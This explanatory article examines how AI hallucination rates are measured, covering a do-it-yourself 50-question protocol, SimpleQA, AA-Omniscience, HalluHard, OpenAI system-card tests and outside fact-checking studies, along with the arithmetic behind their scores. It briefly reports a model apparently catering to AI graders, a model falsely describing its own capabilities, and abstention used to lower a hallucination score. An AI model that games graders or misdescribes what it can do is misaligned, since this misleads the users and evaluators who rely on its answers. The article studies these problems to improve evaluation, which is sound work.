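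To settle the question about Astra, someone would have needed to run the same tasks at launch and again in mid-September, with the same app and settings, and have a person mark both sets without knowing the dates. MarginLab does something similar for Claude Code by running coding tasks every day. With 50 tasks, the success rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The threshold falls to about 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 with 1,400. A model could therefore lose a tenth of its successes without a 50-task test reliably detecting it, and a user who remembers a few good sessions has far less evidence than such a test provides.

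Published scores are a poor substitute for that baseline. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several of Astra's benchmark results after announcing them. Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index at launch, but the firm's *GPT-6 Astra* page later listed it at 53, after the firm had revised the index. Anyone who compared the two scores without knowing about the revision could have mistaken the drop for confirmation that the model had got worse.

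The complaints about Astra are enough to justify an investigation. They don't establish that OpenAI weakened the model or sent people to another one.

### What hands-on testing does better

A benchmark can measure only the faults that its designers thought of. GPT-4o's testers felt that something was off even though OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and OpenAI found the goblin problem because a researcher had noticed an odd word. Hands-on testers can also ask unpublished questions, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. They use the whole product, including its search tool and system prompt, and notice things that become annoying only after several hours.

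Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra caters to AI graders. If it does, a benchmark with a similar grader could miss problems in its work that a person who has to use that work would notice.

### A protocol for 50 questions

A person with a free afternoon can avoid many of these traps. The following procedure is a suggestion, not an established standard.

1. Write the questions and the answers, with a source for each, before opening the model. Make 30 of them ordinary questions, ideally the last 30 facts you looked up. Add ten traps, five about invented people or books and five with false premises. Then add ten controls, five about real but obscure people or books and five with premises that sound false but are true.
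2. Write down the date, the app, the exact model, the subscription, the reasoning setting and whether search is on. Turn off memory and any custom instructions.
3. Ask each question once, in a new conversation, and save the whole reply. Don't reword a question because the answer was bad.
4. Shuffle the replies and hide the model's name. Mark confidence and tone before checking any facts, because an error makes the prose around it look worse.
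5. For confidence, mark each reply as plain, hedged or an abstention. For tone, mark it as suitable, slightly off or unsuitable, and copy out the phrase that caused the problem.
6. For accuracy, mark the reply as right, wrong or an abstention. On a trap, the right answer points out the invention or the false premise. List any other false claims separately.
7. Read all 50 replies in one sitting and look for repeated names, openings and phrases, which are easy to miss one reply at a time.

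The three marks should stay separate, because a single total would not distinguish a true answer that is unpleasant to read, like the Amundsen reply about the South Pole, from a false one that reads smoothly, like the reply about Scott. Replies that are both wrong and plainly worded deserve the most attention.

Only the 30 ordinary questions give even a rough estimate of everyday accuracy. Three wrong answers out of 30 are consistent with a true error rate between 2% and 27%, and six with a rate between 8% and 39%. Ten trap questions are too few for a useful rate, but if the model summarises two books that don't exist, the tester knows that it can invent summaries.

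People can compare two models by giving both the same questions and counting only those that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there are nine such questions and one model got seven of them right, that is weak evidence that it is better, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 18% of the time. They would produce a split of at least eight to one only 4% of the time.

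## How are short factual answers scored?

A benchmark works much like the 50-question protocol, but it has thousands of questions and a model marks the replies. Short questions with one right answer suit this best, because the model only has to compare a name, date or number with an answer key. Many of the hallucination rates in the news come from such tests. These rates are easy to misread because two with the same name can be percentages of different totals.

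### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions written by human trainers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that each question needed a single answer that would not change over time and that a web page could support. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" breaks the single-answer rule because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. Asking which city they met in would fix this.

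The trainers also saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use a question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if their answers differed. These rules favoured obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). About a third of the questions ask for a date.

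Developers usually run SimpleQA without web search, so the model has to answer from memory. A ChatGPT model then marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is marked correct and "I don't know" is marked not attempted. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is marked incorrect, because it adds a false claim to the right name. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies and disagreed with two of the marks.

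### Four scores from the same answers

Suppose a model gets *c* questions right and *i* wrong out of *N*, and abstains on the rest. Those counts give four different scores:

- Accuracy is *c*/*N*, the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The error rate is *i*/*N*, the share of all questions that it gets wrong.
- The conditional hallucination rate is *i*/(*N* − *c*). It leaves out the questions the model got right and gives the share of the others that it answered wrongly.
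- The net score is 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*N*, or right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions.

OpenAI published SimpleQA figures for two of its small models in September 2025. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |
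| Net score | −4 | −51 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it does far worse on the other three scores. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Even its lead in accuracy is doubtful, since OpenAI's April 2025 system card lists its accuracy on the same test as only 20%.

The chance that an answer is wrong is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers the model gave. None of the four scores measures this. Per hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 48 answers, of which 26 (54%) were wrong, and o4-mini gave 99, of which 75 (76%) were wrong. The conditional rate of 33% therefore makes gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers seem more reliable than they were.

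Wei and colleagues also offered a single number, the F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. With *n* abstentions, it is

F = 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

The F-score still often rewards guessing. Answering a question instead of abstaining adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, with probability *p*, adds 2 to the top, so it raises the expected score whenever 2*p* is greater than F. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains by guessing when its answer has more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues credit Kalai with pointing out the problem, and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. The net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

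### Wrong answer keys

A model can lose points for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. To check the key, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions. The judge marked 56 of these answers wrong. Wei and colleagues found that 15 of the 56 were the judge's mistakes, 13 were the trainer's, and 28 came from faulty questions. They estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA was faulty. One question asked for a distance without specifying driving or flying, and another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, a date on which reputable sources disagreed.

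A 3% fault rate in the answer keys matters much more for a good model than for one that gets 60% of the questions wrong, where it hardly matters. If a model is marked wrong on 12 questions in a hundred and three of those have bad keys, a quarter of its apparent errors are not errors.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and removed most questions this similar. They also removed questions that shared a source page and those whose source websites restrict how AI developers may use their content. They then balanced the subjects and answer types, and checked the remaining questions against several sources.

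When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. This keeps a test difficult but also tends to select faulty questions, because every model will appear to fail a question whose answer key is wrong. That may be why they later removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) for ambiguity or conflicting sources, a much higher share than the 3% Wei and colleagues had estimated for the full set.

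SimpleQA Verified also changed how the judge marks numbers. The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure, yet one of their examples accepted 1.75 metres for a man who is 1.73 metres tall. On a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the judge marked 8,333 wrong because the answer key had 8,282. The new version gives the judge an acceptable range for each number, which is 8,199 to 8,365 for this question.

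Haas and colleagues ranked 13 models by F-score in September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.6, GPT-4.1 was fourth and Claude Opus 4 was seventh. But Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-4.1 on net score, which is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong. GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question and got 39.8% right and 59.5% wrong, for a net score of about −20. Claude Opus 4 answered only 35.5% of the questions but got more right than wrong, so its net score was about 3.

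### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis made abstention part of the headline score when it launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The original test, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An agent running GPT-5 wrote the questions from published sources such as official documentation, and discarded or rewrote unclear ones. For example, it rewrote "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" to name the programming language and the operation, because the question made sense only to someone looking at the page it came from.

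Models get no search tool and no supporting documents. The prompt asks for just the answer, and tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash then marks the replies. It uses the same three grades as SimpleQA and adds a fourth, "partially correct", for an answer that is right but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the key is 24.8. A partial answer counts as neither right nor wrong in the net score, and it stays in the denominator of the conditional hallucination rate:

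hallucination rate = wrong/(partial + wrong + abstained)

At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest, 4.8, although its accuracy of 36% was lower than the 39% that GPT-5 and Grok 4 achieved. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about half of all the questions wrong, and its net score works out at about −10. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 16% right, but it abstained so often that its net score was higher than GPT-5's, at about −6.

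Larger open models tended to be more accurate, but they were not consistently better at abstaining. The best model also varied by subject. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law and Grok 4 in health. A hospital choosing a model would therefore learn more from the results on health questions than from the overall ranking.

### What a hallucination rate of 91% means

When Google's Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025, it had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis listed as 54%, and a hallucination rate of 91%. Both figures are possible because the hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not get right. Out of every 100 questions, it got 54 right and about 42 wrong (91% of the remaining 46), and about 4 were abstentions or partial answers.

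The 91% therefore means that Gemini 3 Flash almost never admitted ignorance when it didn't know an answer. About 44% of its answers on this test were false, not 91%, and that share would presumably be much lower on easier questions.

A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, misdefines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%.

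A related mistake is to treat the ratio of two models' conditional rates as the ratio of their errors, when each rate covers only the questions that model didn't get right. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev reported rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Its summary says that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and about 37% wrong. If GLM-5.2 got, say, 25% right, it would get 28% of the other 75% wrong, or 21% of all questions. GPT-5.5 would then make fewer than twice as many errors and give more than twice as many right answers.

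The 86% rate for GPT-5.5 is consistent with the 57% accuracy and net score of 20 on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's page. The 48% for Claude Fable 5 is harder to reconcile with Artificial Analysis's later listing of 65% accuracy and a net score of 43, which imply a rate of about 63%. The page specifies maximum reasoning effort, so the lower figure may come from another setting.

The table lists the top models from successive versions of the page in order. The wrong answers, the last two conditional rates and Gemini 3 Flash's net score are calculated from the published figures.

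| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Conditional rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 54% | 42% | 91% | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 63% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

The share of wrong answers fell by more than two thirds over about a year, while the conditional rate fell by just over a third. The conditional rate leaves out much of the improvement because the models also learned more facts. The last row probably understates the progress, since version 1.1 of the test is harder.

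### The latest standings

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 on 27 October. The firm removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it than on the old one.

On the current page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 takes the first three places for both accuracy and net score, at three effort settings, with a best net score of 67. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third at 8%. Fable 5.2's rate works out at about 57%, but it answers so many questions correctly that it gives only about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions.

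Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the more exact figure for Carbon but describes the model as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions". The true share of wrong answers must be lower, because the rate covers only the questions Carbon did not answer correctly. Voss adds that this was the lowest rate among models with an accuracy of at least 45%. At most 55 questions in a hundred were therefore not answered correctly, and 4.2% of 55 is 2.3, so Carbon gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions.

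As with o3 and o1, the choice between Fable 5.2 and Carbon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores higher. If a wrong answer does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon scores higher, even if its accuracy is only 45%.

### Can a model win by saying nothing?

A model that abstained on every AA-Omniscience question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. In an earlier version of the rankings, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can't store many specialised facts, so it presumably abstained on nearly every question. The hallucination rate therefore means little without the accuracy score.

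The net score has a milder version of the same problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36, but they point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They also suggest reducing the penalty to half a point, which would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of one third. The problem is now less serious at the top of the table, where the leading models score well above 0.

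Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its overall index and counts accuracy and hallucination separately. AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that never answers can't do well because it gets nothing for accuracy. But this combination can also give a model a lower score for knowing more.

Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to its overall score. But its 12 wrong answers would be out of 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, rather than 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. Its overall score would fall even though it gave more correct answers and no more wrong ones. Using the error rate instead of the conditional rate would avoid this.

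### Leaked questions

SimpleQA's questions and answers are all public, so they can end up in a model's training data. If a model has memorised them, its score will overstate how well it knows other obscure facts.

Artificial Analysis originally published only 10% of its questions, so it could check for leaks by comparing scores on the public and private questions. Models that had learned the public questions should do better on them. At the launch of version 1.1, the firm made this comparison for 86 models. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 is perfect, and the models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This is good evidence that leaks had not distorted the rankings, though one model could still have benefited a little without affecting the average.

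Outsiders can't check the answer keys to private questions. Artificial Analysis corrected an unspecified number of wrong questions in October, and Jackson and colleagues did not publish an error estimate like SimpleQA's 3%. Their published instructions to the judge are not entirely consistent. "100.2 million" is correct when the key is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key is 28. Using GPT-5 to write all the questions could also favour OpenAI's models, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, although GPT-5 did not do especially well at launch.

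### Hedges get no credit

SimpleQA marks both South Pole replies wrong, the one that hedged about Shackleton and the one that plainly named Scott. It also gives a hedged right answer the same credit as a confident one. SimpleQA Verified changed this only for replies that list several candidates without choosing one, which it counts as abstentions.

AA-Omniscience leaves even less room to express doubt, since it asks for just the answer. In one of the judge's examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The model says it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the reply counts as an abstention, even though it would be quite useful to someone who could look up both names.

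Giving partial credit for hedges would be difficult, because a judge would have to decide how much doubt "I think" conveys. Asking the model for a percentage is simpler. When Wei and colleagues did this in 2024, models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their stated confidence was consistently too high. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that the more often a model's most frequent answer appeared, the more likely it was to be right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, that answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right. Neither result affects a model's SimpleQA score, so improving only a model's hedging would not raise the score.

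### Memory tests and everyday use

One could argue that GPT-5.5's 86% has little to do with how people use it, because the test asks hard questions that the model must answer from memory, whereas many people use a chatbot that can search the web. Search helps a lot with such questions. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools got nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified, and they recommend that test only for measuring what a model remembers.

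Jackson and colleagues give two reasons why memory still matters. A model needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to recognise what an acronym in the question stands for. It also has to notice that it doesn't know something before it will look it up. A model that answers nearly every question it can't get right may also be slow to search, although AA-Omniscience doesn't test this. Memory also matters because a search can fail.

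The objection that the questions are unusual is stronger. Trainers discarded SimpleQA questions that all four OpenAI models got right, and Artificial Analysis also selects for difficulty, so the error rates on both tests are much higher than most people would encounter. The FACTS Parametric questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) are closer to everyday use in that they cover subjects many users have shown an interest in. Wikipedia supports every answer, so the models have probably seen the facts in training. But the test's designers also kept only questions that models find difficult. These tests are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will mislead someone who asks an everyday question, such as how to freeze cooked rice.

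A model that answers a short question correctly may still get the same fact wrong elsewhere. Wei and colleagues left open whether short-answer accuracy carries over to long replies. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions both on their own and as part of a more complex request. For example, a model might give Einstein's correct birth date when asked only for that, but a different date when describing his life. Accuracy also depended on where a fact appeared in the reply, and right and wrong answers tended to come in runs.

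## How are long answers and everyday questions checked?

Long replies are harder to check than short ones because no answer key can list everything a good biography or piece of medical advice might contain. Researchers therefore usually split a long reply into individual claims and look for evidence for each one.

### Ten claims about Amundsen

Suppose someone asks for a short life of Amundsen, and a model writes this invented paragraph:

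> Roald Amundsen was born in Norway in 1872. He led the first expedition to reach the South Pole, arriving on 14 December 1911 with four companions. The party travelled with ponies and motor sledges. Amundsen kept a photograph of his mother in his sledge. He died in 1928 while searching for the airship *Italia*.

Checking it takes four steps.

1. Split the paragraph into claims that make sense on their own, with names in place of "he" and "the party". A model usually does this. Here it might list ten claims, including "Amundsen was born in 1872" and "Amundsen's South Pole party used ponies".
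2. Search an encyclopedia or the web for evidence about each claim.
3. Have a model judge read the evidence and mark each claim as supported or unsupported. Seven of these claims pass. The ponies and the motor sledges fail because they belonged to Scott's expedition, while Amundsen used dogs. If the search finds nothing about the photograph, that claim usually fails too, although it could be true.
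4. Combine the marks. Three claims in ten failed, so the claim-level error rate is 30%. At the response level, the whole paragraph counts as one faulty answer.

The result depends partly on how the model splits the text. If it counts "ponies and motor sledges" as one claim, two of the nine claims fail and the error rate is 22%.

FActScore established this method in 2023 by checking biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE, which Google DeepMind researchers released in 2024, used Google Search instead, so it could check answers on many more subjects. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) explains that SAFE's model writes a search query for each claim, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

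A model can get a low claim-level error rate by saying very little. The researchers behind SAFE therefore proposed a score that also rewards detail. If an answer has S supported claims and U unsupported ones, and a reader would want about K supported claims, then

- precision P = S/(S + U)
- recall R = S/K, up to a maximum of 1
- score = 2PR/(P + R)

With K set at 20, the Amundsen paragraph has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.35, so it scores 0.47. A single sentence with three true claims scores 0.26. With K set at 3, the single sentence scores 1 and the paragraph 0.82. The tester's view of how much detail a reader wants can therefore decide which answer scores higher.

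Google DeepMind's current set of tests, FACTS, covers recall from memory, use of web search, questions about images, and long answers based on a supplied document. In the document test, an answer passes only if the document supports all of its claims and the answer addresses what the user asked. Without the second condition, a model could pass by writing a single sentence that the document supports.

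Google's model came first on the company's own FACTS leaderboard, which made some people suspicious. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* credits the researchers with using outside data, keeping some questions private and accepting models from other companies, but recommends that researchers with no ties to an AI company repeat the work.

### Wrong claims and faulty answers

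If 1% of a model's claims are wrong and an answer contains 20 independent claims, the chance of at least one error in the answer is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

A company could truthfully advertise an error rate of either 1%, the chance that a particular sentence is wrong, or 18%, the chance that someone who relies on the whole answer will be misled about something.

Real errors are not independent. In the Amundsen paragraph, the ponies and the motor sledges both come from confusing him with Scott. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found runs of wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 20 claims each, and 20 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. The errors affect about 18 answers if they are scattered at random, but only four if they come in groups of five.

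OpenAI has published both kinds of figure. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the news site Aigazine reports the results below. A grading model with web access checked answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Independent claims per answer that would fit |
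|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 7.4 |

An answer with about seven independent claims would produce these figures. Many ChatGPT answers contain more claims than that, which suggests that the errors cluster. But the response-level figure leaves out minor errors, which would lower it even if the errors were independent.

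The size of an improvement also depends on whether claims or answers are counted. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of wrong claims fell by 47%, while the share of answers with a major error fell by 34%.

### HalluHard

Error rates are well above 1% on HalluHard, which was designed to be more difficult. The best model in its published results failed on about 30% of what its judge checked.

Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One legal question is whether a witness can testify that a mechanic said, the night before an alleged assault, that he was leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. After each of the model's first two answers, another model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question about law, research papers or medical guidelines also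 includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

The judge checks whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. In the researchers' example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper to support the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper says the answers should not change over time, so the claim fails even though the reference is correct.

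The judge checks up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, so that long answers don't count more than short ones. In programming, where models rarely cite anything, it searches the whole answer for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist. The table shows some of the failure rates from February 2026.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
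| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| GLM-4.7 Thinking | 67.7% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 59.2% |

Search cut Opus 4.5's average rate across the four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2%, and GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%. These averages are a little awkward because they combine a share of claims in three subjects with a share of whole answers in the fourth. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are more useful for comparing conditions than for choosing a model.

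Opus 4.5's 84% failure rate on research questions can include true statements, because a statement fails if the model attaches the wrong paper to it. Without search, the model has to recall both the finding and the reference. On LongFact, an older set of questions about well-documented subjects, GPT-5 models had an error rate of around 1% even without search. Much of the gap between 1% and 84% must come from the obscure subjects and the demand for citations.

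This also explains why GLM-5.2 had one of the lower hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, at 28%, but a rate of 74.8% on HalluHard without search. A model can lower its AA-Omniscience rate by abstaining. HalluHard requires a detailed answer and counts only the claims the model makes, so a model gets no credit for abstaining on a point. GLM-5.2 could be good at declining to answer short questions and still be poor at recalling which paper supports which sentence.

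Models also seem to abstain less often when they write at length. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects, and the models abstained on these much more often than in the long conversations. They abstained more often on invented paintings and papers than on real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that the training data usually contains traces of an obscure paper, which makes a model more likely to guess. A tester who asks only about invented books may therefore overestimate a model.

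### What happens over several turns

In the subjects that required citations, failure rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes.

Programming conversations showed the opposite pattern. They usually began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up. A long conversation is therefore not always riskier than a short one, but someone who spots a false reference should probably start a new chat before asking the next question.

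Reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate on the legal questions from 46.4% to 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings. At the higher settings both models cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

### Conversations that users had flagged

HalluHard's questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses more ordinary questions, from conversations that ChatGPT users flagged as containing a factual error. The test gives new models these conversations, with identifying details removed, and measures how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged.

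GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was largest at the lowest reasoning settings. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also did better than the models they replaced. OpenAI gives the rates only in charts and expects them to be much higher than the true rates in ChatGPT, because every conversation in the test had already led to a flagged error.

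OpenAI reports the test again in the October update for Sol and Luna and in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

These conversations are useful because they come from real use, but they include only errors that somebody noticed. A false date in a fluent paragraph may never be flagged. The choice of conversations could also bias the comparison. OpenAI says only that they come from "prior models", and if many came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test would concentrate on Sol's particular weaknesses.

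Summaries of such tests often give only the relative change. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of published claims, records that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. A 37.3% fall could be from 10% to 6.3% or from 1% to 0.6%, so the starting rate matters more than the percentage drop to a user deciding whether to check an answer.

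### The test nobody could examine

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reported results of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The Next Web (2026) reported this simply as a fall in the model's hallucination rate.

Forlini found the numbers had changed several times. Archived copies of the announcement from the afternoon of 3 September listed 4.2% and 12.2%. By 5:20 p.m. the numbers were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening they were back to the original figures. OpenAI said that most such results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and how the test is run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers were its best estimates.

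That explanation is harder to assess without knowing the size of the test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. If there were 120 items, 4.2% would mean five errors, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 9%. With 12,000 items, the range would be 3.8% to 4.6%, and a drop to 2% could not plausibly be chance.

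The benchmark may not even test facts about the world. OpenAI lists it in the announcement's table of alignment results, alongside tests of whether the model gets around restrictions. The text above the table describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe what it can do. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the two may be the same test. OpenAI does not say so, but if they are, the 4.2% covers statements like o3's claim to own a laptop and does not measure how often Astra gets a date wrong.

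### Tests by outsiders

Some outside organisations have tested the products people use on questions they might ask. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark it published in October 2026, describes one of the most careful of these tests. The charity asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

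Many answers were reliable, and none of the chatbots repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. A trivia test would often miss the errors they did make. Chatbots gave outdated figures or policies as though they were current. They also gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones, so someone in Scotland could be told the correct English rule and misunderstand their own rights.

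As the title indicates, an answer could also be wrong one day and right the next. Clear inconsistencies were rare, though in one case a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A person who asks only once can't see this. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on nine days out of ten, nine out of ten users will find it reliable, and the tenth will get the wrong answer in the same confident tone. An answer may change because of random word choice, different search results or a change to the product, and repeating the question doesn't show which was the cause.

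Ten weeks of daily questions would produce about 1,540 answers from each chatbot, which is plenty for measuring consistency, but they would cover only 22 questions. A chatbot that got one question wrong every day and the rest right would have an error rate of 4.5%, all due to one unlucky choice of question. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a broader study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%.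 Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

The 45% is measured per answer and covers much more than hallucination, so it can't be compared with a per-claim rate like OpenAI's 0.8%. The 20% is closer to a measure of factual error, but it is also measured per answer, and it applies to products from mid-2025.

### Can a model do the marking?

Full Fact and the broadcasters used people because people can notice a missing caveat, but checking by hand is slow. When Fan and colleagues checked their judge, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to mark about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The table shows how often different markers agreed.

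| Comparison | Does the reference exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge comes fairly close to human agreement, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model. It probably does better than SAFE because it reads more. SAFE uses only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is elsewhere in the document, such as in a table, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. HalluHard's judge opens web pages and PDF files, and it keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has made five attempts.

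These percentages are weaker evidence of SAFE's accuracy if most of the claims were bad. Without search, models typically failed on 80% or more of the research claims. If the students' sample was similar, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with the students about 80% of the time, nearly as often as SAFE did. The sample is also small, drawn from ten answers in one subject.

A judge's mistakes matter in a different way when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong, and a judge catches 90% of the wrong claims but also rejects 2% of the true ones. The measured error rate is then

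0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%

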